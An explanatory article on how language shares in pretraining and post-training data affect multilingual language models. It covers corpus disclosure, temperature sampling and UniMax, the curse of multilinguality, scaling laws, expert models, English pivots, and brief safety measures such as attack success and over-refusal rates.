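# Language shares in pretraining and how knowledge, behaviour and safeguards carry over between languages

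## Language shares, training stages and the measures used

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. That writing covers many languages in very unequal amounts, and English usually has the largest share, often by a wide margin. Much of the later training, which teaches the model to answer questions and decline harmful requests, is also in English. Researchers therefore study how the amount of text in a language affects what a model can do in it, and how far facts, habits and refusals learned in one language carry over to another. They call this carryover cross-lingual transfer, and it can help or harm.

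### The training stages and where languages enter

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers usually measure a training corpus, and each language's share of it, in tokens. A common English word is often one token, while a word in a language that the vocabulary covers poorly is split into several. Meta gave 28,000 of the 128,000 entries in the vocabulary of its 2024 Llama 3 models to languages other than English. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that this shortened encodings and improved results without changing how English text is split.

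Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training stage, and it is where a model acquires most of its knowledge of grammar and the world. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the true next token more likely. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

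The mixture of languages can change during pretraining. The larger version of Apertus, a fully open model family from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, was trained on five successive mixtures. By the token counts in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), web text in languages other than English falls from about 41 percent of the first mixture to about 33 percent of the last. The share of English web text hardly changes, while the combined share of code, mathematics and other special sources grows. Filtering also differs by language. The Apertus team removed the most toxic 5 percent of documents in languages for which it had a classifier, but applied no toxicity or quality filter beyond the 20 largest languages.

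Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good replies and learns to predict the replies. In preference training, annotators compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and an algorithm then makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Meta ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference training for Llama 3. Safety training mostly applies the same two methods to harmful requests, which the model should decline, and to borderline requests that only look harmful, which it should answer.

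Meta published the non-English share of Llama 3's data for each main training stage: 8 percent of pretraining tokens, 3.01 percent of fine-tuning examples and 5.19 percent of preference comparisons. The non-English fine-tuning examples are shorter than average, so they make up only about 1.9 percent of fine-tuning tokens. Native speakers and linguists wrote 2.4 percent of the non-English fine-tuning data by hand, and about a third of that data consists of reasoning problems that Meta translated. The 3.01 percent figure covers only what Meta calls its helpfulness data, so it doesn't show how the safety examples divide by language. Meta concluded that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer to other languages" and collected separate safety data for each language it supported. It also found that requests in lower-resource languages could produce unsafe replies.

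Between pretraining and post-training, the number of languages falls faster than their combined share of the data. Apertus uses text from 1,811 languages in pretraining and 149 in post-training. Meta's pipeline sorted web documents into 176 languages, but its multilingual fine-tuning targeted seven: German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. A model may therefore be pretrained on plenty of text in a language but have no post-training examples of how to behave in it.

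### Who publishes the shares

Few developers publish the language shares of their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families. To pass on language composition, a developer had to give the proportion of every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the data and explain how it identified languages. Two releases passed. One was Llama 2, from 2023. Its successor Llama 3.1 did not pass, because Meta described its language-identification tool but gave no proportions for each language. At most one of the audited releases of Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek, Mistral, Phi and Falcon passed. None of the 14 fully open models passed either, including Apertus, though that failure seems much less serious because anyone can download the Apertus data and calculate the proportions.

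Other surveys report similar findings. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) looked up the data mixtures of six models and found no proportions of any kind for Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Cohere's Aya Expanse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, lists training data among the topics they disclose least about. Developers tend to publish the number of languages instead, which is compatible with almost any mixture. For example, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a corpus of 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in the previous generation.

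Researchers can estimate a model's language shares even when its developer hasn't disclosed them. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had each model generate 100,000 sequences from only the start-of-text marker, ran a language identifier on the results, and used the proportions to estimate the shares in the training data. They tested the method on Llama 2, whose shares Meta had disclosed, and got rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. A rank correlation measures only whether the languages are in roughly the right order, so the exact percentages are less certain. Still, their estimate of 92.3 percent English for Llama 3.1 is consistent with Meta's figure of 8 percent for everything other than English.

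The most complete 2026 tables of training data by language come from papers on encoders, small models that turn text into numbers for search and classification rather than chat. *MrBERT* (2026) gives token counts for each language in its corpus, and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) gives shares for 46 languages at two points in training.

| Model or corpus | English | Largest others | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
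| Common Crawl (public web archive) | 43.0% | Russian 9.8%, German 6.4% | Sample by Takase and Honda |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% | German, French, Russian 0.2% each | Meta's figures, cited by Takase and Honda |
| Llama 3 (2024) | no figure | 8% for all other languages | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 92.3% | Chinese 2.6%, Japanese 1.8% | Estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 74.9% | Spanish 6.2%, Chinese 3.1% | Estimate by Takase and Honda |
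| Qwen 3 (2025) | 73.4% | Chinese 22.8% | Estimate by Takase and Honda |
| Apertus (2025) | no single figure | about 40% for all other languages | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
| MrBERT (2026) | 67.4% | Spanish 8.6%, German 2.9% | *MrBERT* |
| EdgeCoder-Multilingual-61M (2026) | 47.5%, later 38.5% | Russian 4.7%, later 5.0% | *ModernELECTRA* |

In every chat model with an estimate, English makes up a far larger share of the training data than of the web that data is drawn from. Less common languages have very small shares. In the Qwen 3 estimate, all languages outside the web's ten most common add up to about 1 percent, which more than a hundred supported languages would share. MrBERT's corpus has roughly 6,500 times as much English as Irish.

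The table's rows use different units. Most of the makers' figures count tokens, while the estimates count generated sequences. The choice of unit can change a language's share. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for testing tokenizers, builds its training mixture by picking documents one at a time according to a weight for each language, so a language with long documents gets a larger share of the bytes than its weight. Russian made up 54.2 percent of the non-English bytes.

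A small share of a large corpus can also be a large amount of text. Llama 3's 8 percent comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens, roughly twelve times the entire 100-billion-token corpus used to train many of the models in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025).

### Temperature sampling and UniMax

Developers who train on text in its natural proportions, as the Apertus team did within its non-English data, give small languages almost nothing. The usual remedy is temperature sampling. If language *i* has *n_i* tokens of text available, its share *p_i* of the training mixture is

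*p_i* = *n_i*^(1/τ) / Σ_j *n_j*^(1/τ)

where τ, the temperature, is a number the developer picks. At τ = 1 the natural shares survive unchanged. As τ grows the shares flatten, and in the limit every language gets the same. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, list the values behind several well-known multilingual models: 1.43 for mBERT, 2 for XLM, 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. Foroutan and colleagues used 3.3.

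If three languages make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of the available text, their shares at τ = 3.3 become about 57, 28 and 15 percent. If the total number of training tokens stays equal to the number available, the model goes over the smallest language's text about fifteen times, while more than a third of the largest language's text goes unused.

Real corpora are much more lopsided than this. In mC4, a web corpus of about a hundred languages, English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba, the smallest. Chung and colleagues calculated that with τ = 3.33 and a budget of a trillion tokens, training would repeat the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. The model then starts to memorise the Yoruba text instead of learning the language, and its predictions on new Yoruba text get worse. In their runs, this effect did not appear at the smallest of three model sizes, was weak at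 the middle one and was obvious at the largest. With longer training, it appeared at the smallest size too. Earlier researchers may have missed it because they used small models and short runs.

UniMax, their alternative, caps the repetition directly. The developer fixes a total budget and a maximum number of passes over any language's text. The procedure then goes through the languages from smallest to largest. At each one it divides the remaining budget evenly among the languages still waiting. If the current language has enough text to fill that equal portion within the cap, it gets the portion; otherwise it gets its maximum number of passes and the leftover goes to the rest. Here is the same example with a cap of four passes, a number that serves only for illustration:

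| Language | Natural share | Share at τ = 3.3 | Passes | Share under UniMax | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 57% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Middle | 9% | 28% | 3.2 | 36% | 4 |
| Small | 1% | 15% | 15 | 4% | 4 |

Chung and colleagues found that UniMax beat temperature sampling on their multilingual tests, and that the advantage held as models grew. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used UniMax for the massively multilingual models in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs. Capping repetition limits the damage it does but doesn't add new text. In the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their runs, each further pass over the same text adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling. Their curves for Hindi and Swahili show returns shrinking once the data starts to repeat.

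None of these rules determines how many languages to include. A model of fixed size may get worse at each language as more are added, a problem called the curse of multilinguality.

### What the studies measure

Validation loss is the standard measure for pretraining. Researchers set aside text that the model never trains on, then compute how badly the model predicts it:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ_t log *p*(*x_t* | *x_1*, …, *x_(t−1)*)

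Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. For example, Foroutan and colleagues report an English loss of 2.678. On average, that is about as much uncertainty as in a choice among 14 or 15 equally likely tokens.

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so figures for Thai and English are not directly comparable. Longpre and colleagues therefore used a version of the loss designed not to depend on the vocabulary. A low loss also does not guarantee good answers. Foroutan and colleagues trained two models on English plus 25 other languages, with the same amount of English in both. One used natural proportions for the other languages, and the other used temperature sampling. Their English losses were nearly identical, at 2.678 and 2.675, but they scored 50.1 and 43.2 percent on English benchmark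 tests.

The main safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers with unsafe help. A model that refused every request would score zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless test requests that a model declines as if they were harmful. Meta calls much the same two measures the violation rate and the false refusal rate. Its results show that lowering one can raise the other. When Meta put a separate safety filter, Llama Guard 3, around the largest Llama 3 model, violations in English fell by 86 percent and false refusals roughly doubled. In Thai, violations fell by 51 percent and false refusals rose by 39 percent.

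Some replies to harmful requests neither refuse nor help. Meta's testers noted that attacks in lower-resource languages often produced poor-quality text of limited use to an attacker. A scoring rule that counts such replies as successful attacks can make a model look more dangerous in those languages than it is.

### "Low-resource" has no fixed meaning

Languages are called high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text is available for training, but researchers set the threshold to suit their own data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat 20 of 1,811 languages as high-resource. Longpre and colleagues put Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili together in a "low/mid-resource" group because each has less than 0.3 percent as much text as English in their corpus. Yet Hindi is one of the few languages that Meta chose to give dedicated fine-tuning data, and therefore its own safety data, in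 Llama 3. Yoruba is the lowest-resource language in the study by Chung and colleagues, but they considered only about a hundred languages, all with a significant presence on the web. A finding about "low-resource languages" may therefore concern Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, or a language with a few thousand web pages, and it may not apply to both.

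## How adding languages uses up a model's capacity

Adding languages to a training mixture, with nothing else changed, harms the languages already in it in two ways. Each one gets fewer tokens, because the same training budget has to cover more languages, and each shares the model's parameters (its capacity) with more languages. Adding languages can also help, since a model that has learned Spanish needs less Portuguese text to learn Portuguese. The curse of multilinguality sets in when the harm outweighs this benefit. Since 2019 researchers have been measuring where that happens, and how much larger the model and its training data must be to prevent it.

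### Early experiments

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) coined the term "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words and are used for classification rather than conversation, on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. They tested the models on XNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised accuracy, especially in low-resource languages, which in this study meant Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in both high-resource and low-resource languages. Overall accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100.

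Conneau and colleagues then widened the network as they added languages. With the extra width, a model trained on 30 languages did as well as one trained on 7, but an even wider model trained on 100 still did worse. They attributed this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 entries for every model. In another experiment, they enlarged the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 entries to 256,000 and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the number of parameters constant. Average accuracy still rose by 2.8 percent.

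Competition for vocabulary space can't fully explain why adding languages lowers a model's scores. The models in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) read text as images, so they have no vocabulary. Adding languages still lowered their scores on all five benchmarks, even though each language kept the same amount of data. Using a larger model more than made up for the loss.

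Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured the loss of capacity separately from the loss of data. They gave each model a fixed amount of text in one target language, between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, and added text in ten other languages without reducing that amount. They trained over 10,000 models this way, covering 252 target languages. To compare results across languages, they converted each result into the amount of target-language text that a single-language model of the same size would have needed to do equally well.

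For a language with only 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages had the same effect on the largest models as adding 33 percent more text in the target language. For dissimilar languages, the equivalent was 22 percent. The smallest models gained the equivalent of only 12 percent. Even in the best case, 100 million tokens of other languages helped only as much as about 330,000 tokens of the target language, but that is still useful where nobody can collect those 330,000 tokens.

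Performance on high-resource languages fell in every setting. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt performance as much as removing 63 percent of that language's text in the largest models and 88 percent in the smallest. Adding similar languages did slightly more harm here than adding dissimilar ones, which Chang and colleagues found surprising and did not explain.

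For low-resource languages, similarity of grammar accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in how well the models did. Adding geographic distance and shared vocabulary to the calculation raised that only to about 26 percent.

Both studies are now dated. Conneau and colleagues tested models that don't generate text, and the largest model that Chang and colleagues trained had about 45 million parameters. The largest Llama 3 model has roughly 9,000 times as many. Later work has supported the direction of their findings, but specific figures such as "63 percent" don't apply to current chat models.

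### A law for the number of languages

Longpre and colleagues gave about 120 of their 774 training runs to this question. They put together twelve mixtures of between 4 and 50 languages, trained models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters on them, and fitted one formula to the results:

*L* = *L*_∞ + *A*·*K*^φ / *N*^α + *B*·*K*^ψ / *D_t*^β

*L* is the validation loss in a target language *t*, *K* is the number of languages in the mixture, *N* is the number of model parameters, and *D_t* is the number of training tokens in *t*. *L*_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. *A* and *B* set how large those two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow. With one language (*K* = 1), the formula reduces to Chinchilla, the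 standard scaling law for language models.

The exponents φ and ψ describe how the capacity and data terms change as languages are added. A fit to all the languages together gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, adding languages makes the capacity term larger, which is the curse of multilinguality. Because ψ is negative, adding languages makes the data term smaller, as the model learns something useful about each language from the others. Both effects are mild. If the amount of data per language stays the same, doubling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 8 percent and lowers the data term by about 3 percent. Going from 1 language to 50 raises the capacity term by about 54 percent and lowers the data term by about 14 percent.

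With these exponents, adding languages starts to hurt a given language once the capacity term is more than about a third of the data term. When a model has seen little text in a language, the data term is large and extra languages help. As the model sees more text in that language, the data term shrinks but the capacity term doesn't, so extra languages eventually hurt. This would explain why Chang and colleagues found gains for languages with a million tokens and losses for languages with a billion.

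In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared 590-million-parameter models trained on 12 languages and on 200. At equal numbers of tokens per language, the 200-language model had lower loss on the 12 shared languages early in training but higher loss later.

### What it costs to add languages

A developer can use the same formula to work out how to add languages without making the model worse at the existing ones. Suppose the number of languages grows from *K* to *rK*. If the original model made the best use of its training compute, the solution that needs the least compute is to return each term to its old value separately. The capacity term has grown by a factor of *r*^φ, so the model has to grow by a factor of *r*^(φ/α) to cancel that out. The data term has shrunk, so each language needs only *r*^(ψ/β) times its old data. The total amount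 of data still rises, by a factor of *r*^(1+ψ/β), because there are *r* times as many languages.

For a doubling of the languages, Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model needs 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total data. Each language then has 83 percent as much data as before. For a quadrupling, the figures are 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data, or 32 percent less per language. Applied to an imaginary model with 1 billion parameters, 12 languages and 100 billion tokens, this gives:

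| Languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 billion | 100 billion | 8.3 billion | 1 |
| 24 | 1.18 billion | 166 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.96 times |
| 48 | 1.4 billion | 274 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.84 times |

Training compute, the number of calculations needed for training, is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by total tokens. By this law it grows as *r*^0.97, so a model for 24 languages takes about 1.96 times the compute of a model for 12. That is almost the same as training two separate 12-language models. However, the combined model is 18 percent larger than a 12-language model, so it takes more compute to run on every request, including requests in the original 12 languages.

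These figures assume a larger model and more data. If the number of languages doubles while the model size and total number of tokens stay the same, each language's data is halved. The value of β derived from the published ratios is about 0.15, so halving the data outweighs the benefit from the new languages, and the data term rises by about 8 percent. The capacity term also rises by about 8 percent. Longpre and colleagues found that a larger model reduced the penalty more than extra tokens did.

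### How much one language is worth to another

The law for the number of languages treats them all as interchangeable. For the law to fit a real mixture, it has to take account of which languages are in it, and Longpre and colleagues built a second formula for that. It has the ordinary Chinchilla form, with a capacity term and a data term, but it replaces the number of tokens with "effective" data:

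*D*_eff = *S*(*D_t*) + Σ_i *w_i*·*S*(*D_i*) + *w*_other·*S*(*D*_other)

The first part is text in the target language, which counts in full. The second is text in a few chosen transfer languages, each with its own weight *w_i*. The third is all the remaining text, which has a single weight. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for Catalan, for example, five tokens of Spanish would count as one token of Catalan. For each target, Longpre and colleagues chose the three transfer languages that appeared with it most often in their mixtures.

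The function *S* discounts repeated text. If a language has *U* tokens of unique text, *S*(*D*) is simply *D* until the model has gone through all of it once. After that,

*S*(*D*) = *U*·[1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ]

where λ controls how fast repetition loses its value. With λ = 1, four passes over a billion tokens would count as about 1.95 billion tokens, and no number of passes could ever count as more than 2 billion.

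To test the formula, the team fitted it to some of their runs and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On language mixtures left out of the fitting, the Chinchilla law scored 0.61 and an earlier multilingual law scored 0.70. The new formula scored 0.66 with a single weight for all other languages and 0.82 with separate weights for the three transfer languages. So most of the improvement on new mixtures comes from accounting for which languages are in them. The gap was wider on the largest models, where the new formula scored 0.89 and both older laws scored below zero.

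Longpre and colleagues also measured directly how much one language helps another. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of a target language and noted its loss. Then they trained a second model on an even mix of the target language and a source language, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

score = (2·*d*_mono − *d*_bi) / *d*_mono

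where *d*_mono is 42 billion and *d*_bi is the number of tokens that the bilingual model needed. Half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the source language, so if that language made no difference at all, the model would need 84 billion tokens and score zero. A model that needed 80 billion would score about +0.10, and one that needed 100 billion would score about −0.38. A score of +1 would mean that the source language was as good as more text in the target language.

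The full table covers 38 languages and 1,444 source-target pairs. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred of these pairs directly. For the others, they took a model already trained on many languages, trained it further on one, and recorded how its loss changed in the other languages. They then used a statistical model to estimate transfer scores from those changes. The statistical model had an *R*² of 0.85 in cross-validation on the measured pairs, so the general pattern is probably sound, though any single entry could be fairly inaccurate.

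Many of the best pairings are between closely related languages. Swedish helps Norwegian, Indonesian helps Malay, and Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another. English was among the five most helpful source languages for 19 of the 30 targets in the main table, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this is because the web has so much good and varied text in these languages. If so, the ranking partly reflects what is on the web rather than the languages themselves. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language.

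Pairs of languages that share a writing system had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Sharing a language family helped too, but less. The negative scores mean that, on average, adding a second language slowed the model's learning even when the two shared a script. This is consistent with the negative ψ in the first law, because ψ describes only the data term, while the transfer score is the net result after the two languages have competed for the same parameters. The competition eases in larger models, where the scores of badly matched pairs moved closer to zero.

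There is some disagreement over why similar languages help each other. Longpre and colleagues think the effect of script shows that they do so mainly by sharing pieces of words in the vocabulary. Chang and colleagues found that shared vocabulary explained very little once they had accounted for grammar. In the pixel models, adding languages in a familiar script reduced performance on the original languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts. Both explanations favour choosing related languages. But it remains unclear whether writing two languages in the same alphabet would help a model that learns both, because the three studies used very different models and amounts of data, and languages that share a script are often also related and grammatically similar.

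Transfer is also often lopsided. Across all pairs, the correlation between how much language A helps B and how much B helps A was −0.11, which is close to zero. Pairs that share both family and script, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, tend to help each other about equally. Chinese and Persian don't, nor do Russian and Vietnamese. A developer who knows that one language helps another therefore still has to measure the reverse.

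Someone who needs only one language could avoid competition between languages by training a model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared this with taking a model already trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages and continuing its training in the one language. For models with 2 billion parameters, the multilingual start was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text. The corpus used in these experiments has 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and 0.77 billion of Swahili, so reaching even 144 billion tokens would mean going through the Hindi text 18 times or the Swahili text nearly 190 times. For languages like these, the multilingual model is the better starting point in practice.

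### Where the law stops applying

In the runs behind the law for the number of languages, every language had an equal share of the training data, but real mixtures are far from equal. If a model's training data is 92 percent English and the rest covers a hundred languages, it isn't obvious what *K* should be, because the formula would count a language with a few million tokens the same as English. Sampling languages evenly also requires repeating the smaller languages' data many times, which this law ignores, though the effective-data formula accounts for it.

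The mixtures also stopped at 50 languages, and there is evidence that the law doesn't extend much further. Dag and colleagues refitted it to their own runs with 1, 12 and 50 languages and used it to predict losses with 200. The typical error was 0.63, compared with 0.10 for a plain Chinchilla formula that used only the model's size and each language's own tokens, ignoring the number of languages. The average penalty they measured for going from 12 languages to 200 in an ordinary model was only 0.08. This was a hard test, because their runs used temperature sampling instead of equal shares and many of their models had a different architecture. Still, the 1.18 and 1.66 figures are rough guidance at best for a model with several hundred languages.

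The curse is not a mathematical necessity either. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how much room a model needs in principle. A language model represents a word's meaning as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Bafna and colleagues set three conditions for a perfect multilingual space. Concepts must have the same pattern of similarities in every language. A word must be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, in any language. And no two words may be so close together that the model can't tell them apart.

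They proved that the number of dimensions needed to meet these conditions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof constructs each word's representation by joining two parts: one for the concept, which is the same in every language, and a short one that marks the language. The markers have to be different enough to distinguish but similar enough that they never outweigh the concept. The number of such markers that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, so a few extra dimensions make room for many more languages. They calculated that 30 would be enough for the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

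Bafna and colleagues conclude that the curse seen in practice comes from the data and the conditions of training. That seems right for the arrangement of meanings, which is all their theorem covers. But a model also needs parameters to store each language's words, spelling and grammar, which don't reduce to a short marker. The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. Foroutan and colleagues, who tested mixtures of 25 to 400 languages, likewise attribute the curse to limited capacity and to mixtures that give too much weight to low-quality text, rather than to the number of languages itself.

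The law predicts only loss, which is its most important limit for the question of safeguards. Longpre and colleagues did not test whether a model whose Hindi loss stays the same after the number of languages doubles would still answer questions in Hindi as well as before, or refuse the same requests. Dag and colleagues got mixed results on ordinary benchmarks. A design that cut the loss penalty for 200 languages also gave larger gains with 200 languages than with 12 on a grammar test, but smaller gains on two tests of common sense and story completion.

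### Giving languages their own parameters

If languages compete for parameters, one remedy is to give them separate ones. Some designs add a small module for each language to a shared model. Others use separately trained models, called experts, for different groups of languages.

Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, tried the second approach on 16 languages, paired by grammatical similarity. They made eight copies of an existing multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained each copy further on one pair. For comparison, they trained a single copy on all 16 languages with the same total of 10.5 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. The eight copies averaged 12.19 and the single copy 12.97. Perplexity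 improved in all 16 languages, most of all in Hindi, where it fell from 14.28 to 11.25.

They also tried 16 experts with one language each, which would remove the competition completely. This was worse than the pairs for every language except Swahili, which the procedure had paired with Vietnamese, a very distant language. So a model with enough capacity still benefits from a second language, as long as it is a suitable one.

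Experts also have an advantage when a developer adds a language later. Blevins and colleagues could train a new expert from a related one without changing the others, whereas further training of a shared model risks making it worse at the languages it was already trained on. But eight experts take up eight times as much storage as one model, even though only one has to run at a time.

Training similar languages together also requires deciding how to group them. *Group then Scale* (2025) describes a method that measures how similar languages are by how they change a model's parameters, then gives each group of similar languages its own experts inside a single model. Measuring similarity requires a separate round of training for each language, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of languages.

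A mixture-of-experts model can store many more parameters without needing many more calculations per token. It replaces some layers of the network with several parallel versions, called experts. A small trained component called a router selects an expert for each token, and only that expert runs. The largest of the main models that Dag and colleagues trained used 590 million parameters for each token and stored 9.7 billion.

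They trained 64 such models, varying the size, the number of experts and the number of languages. They then measured how much the loss in the same 12 languages rose when the mixture grew from 12 languages to 200, with the tokens per language held equal:

| Experts | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary model) | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

With 32 experts, the penalty for adding languages was 83 percent smaller than in an ordinary model. Repeating the comparison at one model size with different random starting points gave reductions of 84, 83 and 66 percent, so the effect is real but its size varies. The penalty also shrank when two other sets of languages replaced the original 12. The experts added parameters without changing the data for each language, so this is good evidence that a shortage of parameters causes most of the curse of multilinguality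 in models of this kind.

The average loss across languages can recover while many individual languages remain worse off. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a model with 32 experts from 50 languages to 200. With 1.92 times the training compute, the average loss across the original 50 languages returned to its old level, but 32 of them were still worse off than before, and gains in the other 18 made up the difference. With 2.32 times the compute, none of the 50 was worse off than before.

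## How the English share affects the other languages

Developers tend to keep the English share high because much of the demand for their models is in English. Whether this harms the other languages depends mostly on whether the English text replaces text in those languages or is added to it.

### Replacing text and adding text

Foroutan and colleagues tried both. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages, from German and Chinese to Swahili and Haitian Creole. They used temperature sampling to divide the non-English text among the 29 languages.

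In the first set of runs, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a larger English share left fewer tokens for the other languages. The English share went from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The average loss in the other languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40 percent, then rose.

In the second set, every model trained on about 90 billion non-English tokens plus a varying amount of English. The added English did not harm the other languages, even at the highest share tested, 60 percent (134 billion English tokens). This held for both model sizes.

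The token counts for Swahili show how the two sets differ:

| English share | Swahili share | Swahili tokens, 100 billion in total | Swahili tokens, 90 billion non-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9% | 897 million | 1,005 million |
| 40% | 0.7% | 672 million | 996 million |
| 60% | 0.4% | 431 million | 1,005 million |

When English makes up 60 percent of both mixtures, Swahili has the same share of each but more than twice as many tokens in the second. The two models did not do equally well in the other languages, even though the percentages were the same.

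So 40 percent is roughly where a budget of 100 billion tokens starts to leave too little text for these 29 languages, not a general limit on English. Commercial models train on far more tokens. A language with a hundredth of a percent of Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens would have about 1.6 billion, more than the Swahili text in any of these runs. But a larger model can also learn from more text, so 1.6 billion tokens may still be too few for it.

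In the first set, the other languages' text shrank by 40 percent before their loss clearly rose. English may have made up for the missing text, or that text may have been of little use to a model of this size. The second set suggests that the text was of little use, because increasing English from 22 billion tokens to 134 billion barely changed the other languages' loss. If English were a good substitute for their text, the increase should have lowered it. The first few billion tokens of English could still have helped, since every run in the second set included some English.

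Adding English without removing other text takes more compute. The model with 60 percent English trained on 224 billion tokens, so it needed more than twice the compute of a model in the first set. A developer with no compute to spare has to replace text in other languages with English, and a larger English share then eventually makes the model worse in those languages.

The second result fits the scaling law from Longpre and colleagues. In that law, the demand on a model's capacity grows with the number of languages, and here the number stayed at 30. The result differs from what Chang and colleagues found in models of up to 45 million parameters, where extra text in other languages hurt languages with plenty of data. The smallest model here is about 24 times as large as the largest of those, which probably explains much of the difference. The results are also weighted averages over 29 languages,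 so a few languages may have got worse without changing the averages much.

Benchmark scores in the other languages didn't fall in either set, even where the loss rose. This is only weak evidence that those languages were unharmed, because models this small do poorly on many of the tests. In a later experiment, one of the 3-billion-parameter models scored about 31 percent in English on a version of MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing gives 25 percent.

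A language's share of the training data only partly predicts its test scores. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) compared small models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese in different proportions and orders. Without fine-tuning, a language's share explained about half of the variation in its scores. After fine-tuning, it explained 37 percent for English and Dutch and 14 percent for Chinese.

### English and Russian as pivots

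A pivot language is a language included heavily in the training mixture to help the others. If pivots help mainly by being similar to the other languages, Russian should help Ukrainian and Bulgarian more than English does. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with 1.1-billion-parameter models and 13 languages that are Slavic, use the Cyrillic script, or both. They used English, Russian, or an equal mix of the two as the pivot.

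English and Russian worked about equally well as pivot languages up to a pivot share of 50 percent. From 60 percent, when the other languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. A mix of both gave the lowest loss. The team concluded that the two complement each other, with English adding variety and Russian adding similarity.

The token counts suggest a simpler reason why the mix came out ahead. In the runs with English as the pivot, Russian was still in the mixture as an ordinary language, and with Russian as the pivot, English was still there too. In both cases the second large language took text away from the 13 smaller ones. With a pivot share of 40 percent, they were left with:

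| Pivot | Text for the 13 other languages |
|---|---|
| English | 46.7 billion tokens |
| Russian | 42.0 billion tokens |
| English and Russian | 60.0 billion tokens |

The joint runs gave the smaller languages 28 percent more text than the English runs and 43 percent more than the Russian runs. The extra text alone could explain why these languages had lower loss in the joint runs. Russian also matched English even though the Russian runs gave the smaller languages about 10 percent less text than the English runs, so Russian may be a somewhat better pivot for them than the results suggest. The experiment also can't show how English would do with no Russian present.

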